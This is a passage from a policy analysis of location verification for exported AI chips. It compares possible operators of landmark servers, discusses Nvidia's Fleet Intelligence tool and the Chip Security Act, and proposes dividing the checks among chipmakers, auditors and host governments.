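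**Commercial cloud and geolocation firms** could start soonest. Cloud companies already have machines and secure buildings near many of the chips, and the H100 prototype used Google's cloud for its landmark servers. But cloud companies are also among the biggest buyers of AI chips, so one of them could end up checking itself or a competitor. Geolocation firms don't have that conflict, but they have a service to sell. GeoComply, which checks where online gamblers are, has published a paper on the subject, and a regulator should put any accuracy claims in it through an acceptance trial before relying on them.

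**Public measurement networks** such as RIPE Atlas are cheap and open to outside scrutiny. RIPE Atlas belongs to a non-profit association, and anyone can look up most of its results. But its probes run standard tests such as pings and can't check a chip's signature. Volunteers host the probes and report where they are, so a smuggler could host one and give a false position. Publishing every result would also let competitors and attackers see where the chips are. The network is better suited to checking the landmark servers than to checking chips.

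| Operator | Independence | Access to chip keys | Cost | Legal authority | Acceptance by host countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Weak, because failed checks can cost it sales | Issues the certificates and controls the firmware | Small compared with its profits | Can refuse supply, but can't fine anyone | Fair, since it is already a supplier |
| BIS | Independent of buyers and sellers, but not of US policy | Needs the chipmaker's help | Needs new funding | Strongest | Probably the lowest |
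| Accredited auditors | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Need the chipmaker's help | Fees, plus the cost of accreditation | Only what BIS gives them | Better if the auditor is local |
| Cloud and geolocation firms | Cloud firms buy chips, and geolocation firms want contracts | Need the chipmaker's help | Low at first | Only what contracts provide | Good where they already operate |
| RIPE Atlas | Good for the network, uncertain for each probe | Can't check signatures | Very low | None | Good for research, doubtful for enforcement |

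### The chipmaker's interest in sales

A chipmaker earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or ends up in Shenzhen. The shipments to Russia described earlier were worth about $37,500 per chip. At that price, the 450,000 chips in Tavenner's smuggling estimate would be worth about $17 billion. Resellers and smugglers would keep some of that, but the chipmaker's share would still be far more than any landmark network costs. A chipmaker can therefore afford to run good servers, but it has a financial reason to prefer that they find few smuggled chips.

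Liability supports the same conclusion. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia is responsible for what happens after a distributor resells its chips only if it has "knowledge" of a planned diversion. A failed location check would be a warning sign that obliges the chipmaker to investigate, and less precise servers would give it fewer such signs.

The operator could benefit without falsifying anything. It could clear chips using a calibrated curve instead of the physical limit, or treat every missing reply as a network fault. Both choices can look like reasonable engineering, and outsiders couldn't judge them without seeing the rule and the raw RTTs.

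The chipmakers' lobbying shows how much sales to China matter to them. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies pressed the Trump administration to remove or soften limits on these sales in the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to fight an earlier bill of his, and that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in a single quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China. This commercial interest is not evidence that Nvidia would tamper with measurements, and most of the lobbying concerned limits on legal sales rather than location checks.

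Chipmakers have reasons to run honest checks, too, because a smuggling scandal makes tighter limits on legal sales more likely. They also have leverage over buyers that BIS lacks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

Avellar and Grunewald are therefore right to want the chipmakers' firmware, money and leverage, but a chipmaker can contribute all three without being the only party that times the chips.

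Under the plan, BIS would periodically ask exporters or end users to start the checks. An owner who chooses when to start a check could do so while the chips are in the right place and move them afterwards. The server's operator should start the checks instead, at times the owner can't predict.

### What Nvidia runs today

Nvidia already has a system of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring large groups of GPUs. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) describes it as a free managed service, also available as an open-source project, that shows customers where their GPUs are, how well they are running and whether anyone has altered them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool estimates location from server data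 and communication delays. Avellar and Grunewald add that Nvidia runs the servers at the other end of that communication.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA said it would also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips were still there.

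The announcement doesn't give the landmark servers' locations, their number or how accurately they can locate a chip. The 20-mile figure discussed earlier isn't a measurement of Fleet Intelligence. Without the servers' positions, nobody outside Nvidia can work out their clearances and so determine which borders the tool can handle. The tool might easily rule out China for a chip in Johor but be unable to tell Johor from Singapore. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that Nvidia would not elaborate when Reuters asked whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

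Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia also gave no start date for the tool, list of chip models or penalty for companies that refuse to use it, and didn't say whether BIS would see the data outside an audit. Voltgrid also cites a Tech Times report that the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. If that is right, a delay measured for an H100, the model on open sale in Shenzhen, may show where a server is without proving which GPU is inside it.

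The 100,000 GPUs amount to less than a quarter of the number in Tavenner's smuggling estimate. Joining has also been voluntary until now, and smugglers had little reason to join, so a clean record among those GPUs wouldn't show much about the rest. The new requirement will cover companies that didn't volunteer, but not a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never presents itself as a cloud provider.

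### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress may soon make some form of location checking compulsory. Faisal reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so the latest detailed version dates from June.

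The bill has become less strict about using timing to locate chips since its introduction in May 2025. AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a machine-generated summary of the original, says the Secretary of Commerce would have to mandate location verification mechanisms. Avellar and Grunewald quote similar wording in their 2026 paper. But the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 requires only a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern.

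Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered similar text for the House defence bill in June. It lets Commerce choose among mechanisms that include:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic statements from a US company, or another organisation Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- ping-based location verification through a "trusted landmark" server

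(The bill calls the statements attestations, but they are a company's word, not a cryptographic proof.)

So Commerce could satisfy this version of the Act without timing any chips. Faisal describes the measure in the defence bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that timing is still optional. Commerce could also vary the mechanism by region and by company. For example, it could use a few shared servers to cover places far from any border, and require on-site servers or audits close to one.

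The June text also weakens a reporting requirement, which affects the choice of operator. The March version, which Rehman quotes, obliged Commerce to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a prohibited place. Under the June version, Commerce "may" include that requirement. Without it, a chipmaker that ran the servers could see a chip fail and, unless some other rule applied, not report it.

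The main requirement also doesn't name anyone who must carry it out. It applies to the chip, and Commerce has to seek public comment on which categories of people and companies to cover. The Congressional Budget Office reads the bill as putting the duty on exporters. FDD Action, a campaign group that supports the bill, reads it as putting the duty on chip manufacturers (*H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act*, 2026). The June text exempts companies that only fabricate chips, so it could cover Nvidia but not TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Commerce could also demand information from anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing, guarding or overseeing an exported chip. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and user, although Rehman objects that the bill doesn't require it to.

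Under another clause of the June text, Commerce doesn't have to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. So if the very quick reply needed at close borders, such as in Hong Kong or Johor, turned out to require new hardware, the Act wouldn't oblige Commerce to demand it.

Under the June deadlines, a law that took effect at the end of December 2026 would require a report to Congress by late July 2027, proposed rules by late September and a final rule by the end of the year.

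### What the industry objects to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster replied in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

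Foster is a cosponsor recalling private conversations, so isn't a neutral witness. Nvidia's decision less than three weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that a basic check is feasible. The word "untested" still fits the close borders, because we learn little about them even from Alpay and Alpay's tests on rented AI chips.

Sellers also worry about delay. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, who fears that honest customers will face "an entirely new layer of compliance" and that the new US rules could be "vilifying an entire region". But Rudometkin would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. The June text partly provides for this, because Commerce's report could recommend looser export rules for chips that have a security mechanism.

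Security is a more serious objection. A location check gives a valuable machine another outside connection, and the results from many owners together would map the world's AI data centres. The processor that relays messages to the chip should therefore accept only short messages in a fixed format. The server's operator could store a registration number for each chip, while BIS keeps the owner's name. Under the June text, Commerce must give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms later.

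Finally, foreign buyers may prefer chips from a country that doesn't track them. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and the bill's other conditions were met. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The waiver provision addresses this objection, but it also gives chipmakers another decision to lobby over.

### Consent from host countries

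A landmark server is an ordinary machine in a rented rack, so an operator can often install one with only a contract. The host government can still forbid it, demand its records or order the data centre to switch it off.

How much a country's refusal to host servers matters depends on the clearance. If Malaysia refused, a server in Singapore could still rule out China for chips in Johor and Kuala Lumpur. Servers in Gdańsk and Seoul have to be near the chips, so servers abroad couldn't replace them, but Poland and South Korea are US allies and would probably agree to host them. Hong Kong is more difficult because an on-site server is essential there, and the authorities with power over the building answer to Beijing.

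Host governments may be more willing to cooperate if they get something in return. Malaysia requires notice before US-designed AI chips leave the country, and servers that could tell whether a chip is in Johor or Singapore would help enforce that rule. Sharing the results with Malaysia would also let it challenge a false accusation.

Privacy law is another possible obstacle. Under the June text, Commerce would have to explain how its rules apply in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad, and allow unusual arrangements where the law requires them. One arrangement would keep the raw measurements in the host country and send BIS only a signed pass or fail. BIS would then depend on someone in that country to check the calculation.

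China objects to location features altogether. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the following week it also published a statement opposing kill switches.

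A timing reply is a signed number that gives no one control over a chip. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a geofence that would stop the chip from working outside a permitted area. But Beijing can reasonably object that the company that installs location firmware could install something else later. Publishing the code for outside inspection would reduce that concern but not remove it, because inspectors would also have to confirm that each chip runs the published version.

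Detecting smuggled chips does not require China's consent, because the servers are outside the country and a chip in Shenzhen fails the test whether or not it responds. Consent matters for chips that the United States has licensed for China, such as some H200s. Those chips are meant to be in China, so BIS would want to confirm which site they are at, probably using servers on Chinese soil. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored on the mainland to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Beijing could therefore block the checks, and buyers might turn to Chinese chips.

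### Dividing the work

No single operator has the independence, the technical access and the legal authority. Dividing the work would let each of them contribute what it does best:

1. Chipmakers write the firmware, publish the public keys of exported chips and pay into a common fund.
2. Three organisations run separate landmark servers. In Southeast Asia, they might be Nvidia, an accredited auditor and a university or agency that the host government chooses.
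3. BIS publishes the rule for passing, assigns the auditors, pays them from the fund and receives every result.
4. RIPE Atlas probes and the other landmark servers check that each server is where its operator says it is.
5. BIS inspects sites where chips fail, along with a random sample of sites where they pass.

A chip would pass if at least two of the three servers cleared it. Nvidia could keep using the servers it already has, but it couldn't clear a smuggled chip alone. The host country would have a real part in the system, and the owner wouldn't choose the auditor. If the network cost $12.5 million a year and covered only the 100,000 GPUs now in Fleet Intelligence, the chipmakers would pay $125 a year per GPU, about 0.3% of a GPU's $37,500 price.

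The weakest part is the assumption that only one operator would be dishonest. Nvidia wants sales and the host government may want data centres, so both could prefer that a chip pass. BIS could require the auditor's server to be one of the two that clear a chip. The auditor could then fail every legitimate chip in the country, though BIS would soon notice and could send an inspector. Wrongly failing legitimate chips is easier to detect than clearing smuggled ones, so giving the auditor this veto is probably the better risk.

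The system would also still depend on the chipmaker. If the chipmaker certified a key that belonged to no real chip, all three servers would accept replies that used it. BIS could compare the number of published keys with sales records, but it would have to rely on the chipmaker for those too.

To catch mistakes that timing can't reveal, BIS could use random return requests, another method that Avellar and Grunewald propose. BIS would pick a chip by serial number and tell its owner to send it to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If 5% of the chips that pass were missing, 60 random requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. In a group of 10,000 chips, 60 requests a year would affect 0.6%. For comparison, Avellar and Grunewald cite a US supercomputing centre that already replaces about 0.45% of its GPUs each year because of faults.

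But return requests work badly at the closest borders. A smuggler could drive a chip from Shenzhen to the US consulate in Hong Kong, or from Johor to the embassy in Singapore, well before the deadline. On-site servers in those places are also the most exposed to the chip owner, so BIS would have to rely on surprise visits, and it is short of people to make them. Visits in Hong Kong would be harder still, because American inspectors would need the cooperation of a government that answers to Beijing.
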